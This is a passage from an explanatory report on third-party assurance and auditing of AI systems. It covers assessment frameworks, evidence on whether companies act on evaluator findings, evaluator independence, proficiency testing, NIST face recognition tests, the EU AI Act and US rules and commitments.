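AVERI aims its levels at a handful of large companies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for ordinary organisations that build or use AI. The paper defines an audit as a check of a system's results, usually after release. Its version of assurance also examines how people designed, built and used the system, and recommends improvements along the way.

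The framework has four tools:

- a table of who is responsible for what at each stage
- interview questions for everyone involved, including users and the people affected
- a rubric for rating the process and the results against good practice
- a template for the final report

An assessor of the invoice reader would talk to the clerks as well as the engineers. This could uncover problems a benchmark misses, such as clerks approving totals without looking at them.

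Kim and colleagues tried the framework on a tool that tags business documents at a large private firm and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing. They also interviewed six experts. They report early signs that the framework is usable and finds problems specific to each system.

This evidence is modest because the researchers who designed the framework also ran both trials. Neither the trials nor the six interviews compared it with other methods, so nobody knows whether it finds more problems than an ordinary audit would. Kim and colleagues say it needs larger and longer studies. Their definition of "third-party" is also loose. It requires only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, builds and deploys the system, so a colleague from another department could qualify, whereas ISO/IEC's definition would make that colleague first-party.

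### Do companies act on what evaluators find?

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, provides the best evidence so far. Its four researchers collected 449 reports on leading AI models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, from March 2023 to August 2026. Of the 1,120 separate findings in these reports, the researchers classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard, and 179 of these met their criteria for significant risk.

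For 154 of the 179 (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company took a concrete step, such as changing a model or adding a safeguard, and publicly linked it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% may include problems that companies fixed, because the study counted no response if a company fixed a problem quietly or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. The true share of significant findings that led to a proper response could therefore be anywhere from 14% to nearly 100%. Outsiders can't tell where in that range it falls, which is a serious problem in itself.

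Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, also helped write the access levels and the AVERI proposal, so he already favoured stronger oversight. That could have influenced how the team classified findings, though probably not enough to account for most of the 154. The study covers safety findings, and companies may respond differently to a wrong accuracy figure, which is often easier to correct.

### The case against relying on outside evaluators

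Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that much of the independence in AI evaluation is only apparent. By his reading, the employment check in AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, doesn't cover recent jobs at an AI company, past consulting or pending job offers. He also says the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor but doesn't expressly forbid control by one, and that it allows donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

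Tighter rules could close most of these gaps. Bak-Coleman's other objection, that an evaluator may soften a report to be invited back, is much harder to address. Disclosure wouldn't help, because every evaluator who depends on voluntary access has the same incentive. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes the same imbalance, in which developers decide who gets access and in what form, and researchers who investigate without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats.

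A legal right of access would weaken this hold over evaluators. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that existing US public law, including government purchasing rules, already provides a basis for more rigorous and continuous evaluation. For example, a public agency could refuse to buy a system unless the supplier let an evaluator the agency chose test it every year.

Strong beliefs can bias an evaluator, just as money can. An evaluator may be convinced that AI is dangerous, or that fears about it are exaggerated. *Key Institutional Considerations* acknowledges that such political and ideological conflicts are harder to spot and contain than financial ones. Using several evaluators with different views would help, provided that they report their disagreements.

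Requiring every supplier to have an audit at AVERI's prices would also drive small companies out of the market and leave it to large ones. A sensible response is to match the check to the possible harm, so that a system that reads invoices needs a few days of testing and a medical system needs much more.

Sceptics also argue that the methods are too immature to support a formal audit. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* reports that auditors lack shared standards and tools, and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of assessment could protect AI companies more than people. A company with a favourable but shallow report may face fewer questions than one with no report. These are good reasons not to treat every audit as a seal of approval, but they don't justify relying on developers' own tests, which use the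 same immature methods.

### How other industries check the checkers

A laboratory that tests drinking water or steel usually has to show that it is competent. An accreditation body sends specialists to examine its staff, equipment, methods and records against ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Accreditation covers a specific list of tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water can't claim to be accredited to measure bacteria. Likewise, a laboratory that tests AI systems could be accredited to test invoice extraction but not medical diagnosis.

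Accredited laboratories also take part in proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares each result, $x$, with an assigned value, $X$:

$$z = \frac{x-X}{\sigma},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation that the organiser considers acceptable for the purpose. A $z$ between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, and one beyond 3 in either direction requires action.

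For AI testers, the sample could be a fixed copy of an open model and 1,000 bills. Suppose the assigned accuracy is 90% and $\sigma$ is 1.5 points. A laboratory that reports 84% has a $z$ of −4. Because every laboratory tests the same model on the same bills, chance differences in the choice of bills can't explain the gap, so the laboratory has to look for a fault in its own work, such as a test harness that cuts off long answers. The organiser could also plant errors in the answer key to see which laboratories notice them.

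Under US rules, for example, a medical laboratory receives five samples three times a year for most regulated tests and must get at least 80% of the results right. Staff must treat the samples as they would patients' samples and may not compare results with other laboratories before the deadline.

Somebody also has to inspect completed audits. In the US, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit listed companies. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in its 2023 inspections, the auditor lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. The board picks riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But even a profession with decades of standards needs outside inspection. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

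### NIST's face recognition tests

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000, and has run a continuous programme since 2017. Developers from around the world submit their software as compiled files. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs that the developers never see, such as mugshots and pictures from visa applications. It publishes the results with the developers' names and charges them nothing.

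In the test that compares two photographs, the software gives each pair a similarity score and declares a match above a threshold. Two kinds of error are possible:

$$\text{false match rate} = \frac{\text{pairs of different people declared a match}}{\text{all pairs of different people}},$$

$$\text{false non-match rate} = \frac{\text{pairs of the same person declared different}}{\text{all pairs of the same person}}.$$

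A developer could make either the false match rate or the false non-match rate look good by moving the threshold. NIST prevents this by comparing developers' false non-match rates at the same false match rate, for instance one in a million. Even that rate can be too high, since a police search through ten million photographs would produce about ten false matches.

The programme prevents several problems that affect developers' own figures. Developers can't train on the test photographs or choose the test settings. They also can't submit 50 versions and publish the best, because NIST accepts a new version from each developer only once every four months and reports the results itself.

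Public testing can also reveal problems that no developer advertises. In 2019 NIST published results by sex, age and race or country of birth for 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, using 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. For many algorithms, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common in some groups as in others, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not have shown.

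Outsiders still have to trust NIST to label the photographs correctly. A shop with a dim camera above the door can expect worse results than NIST got with visa photographs. The submitted software may also differ from the product on sale. The approach is harder to extend to large language models, because few developers would hand over their weights.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Rules can require a company to publish an accuracy figure or give it to customers, and they can also give outsiders the right to see the evidence or run a test. The EU's AI Act imposes a broad duty to state accuracy but gives only a few outsiders the right to check it.

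The accuracy rules apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products such as medical devices, and AI for listed purposes such as hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. An ordinary invoice reader isn't on the list. If the company adapted it to read job applications and rank the candidates, it would be, and the company would have these duties:

| Subject | What the provider must do | Who sees the evidence |
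|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (Article 15) | Achieve an "appropriate" level and perform consistently throughout the system's life | Depends on the duties below |
| Instructions for use (Articles 13 and 15) | State the level of accuracy, the metrics and the foreseeable circumstances that could change it | Organisations that deploy the system |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Describe the tests and metrics, and keep dated and signed test reports | Authorities that ask for it |
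| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Make the system record events automatically, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | The provider, the deployer and authorities |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use | The provider and authorities |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't say how to measure it. It requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, with help from bodies such as metrology institutes. The logs the Act requires record what the system did, but not necessarily whether it was right.

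For most listed purposes, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own compliance. Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, need an outside assessor, called a notified body, unless the provider fully applies recognised European standards. AI in medical devices and other regulated products follows the assessment rules for those products, which often require a notified body. National authorities can demand the documentation and test data, and in limited cases the source code. Customers and researchers have no such right, so they largely have to trust the provider's self-assessed accuracy figures.

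Under the Act, these duties were due to apply to the listed purposes from 2 August 2026. But the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their 2025 deadline for the detailed standards. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties until the standards were ready, with a final date of December 2027 for the listed purposes and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Buyers should check which date applies to a product before they rely on the Act for evidence.

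### The EU code for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how they can comply. Most leading American developers signed at least its safety chapter, but Meta refused.

Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They don't have to use independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they have searched properly and found nobody suitable. The code requires companies to give these evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define it precisely. Charnock and colleagues suggest that their three levels of access match the three standards the code mentions: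 best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods.

The Commission has stronger powers than these evaluators. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand access to a general-purpose model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. These powers concern compliance and serious risks, so they are unlikely to help a customer who doubts a benchmark score.

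### American laws and the White House Accord

For an ordinary claim such as "95% accurate at reading invoices", the most relevant American rule is the ban on deceptive advertising, which the FTC used against Workado. A company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before advertising it. But it doesn't have to show customers its evidence, and they usually learn about it only if the FTC investigates.

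State laws on the most advanced models focus on catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. Developers must say how much outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

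A New York City law requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects or favours people of different sexes and ethnic groups. It doesn't test whether the tool picks the best candidates, so a tool that chose at random could pass.

The most recent American commitments are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for four layers of oversight: internal controls on advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the others. President Trump called the accord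 morally binding, but it creates no legal duties.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies will also "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

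The Accord covers safety controls, not accuracy claims in general. As Desai points out, it doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and there is no deadline for the auditor to finish.
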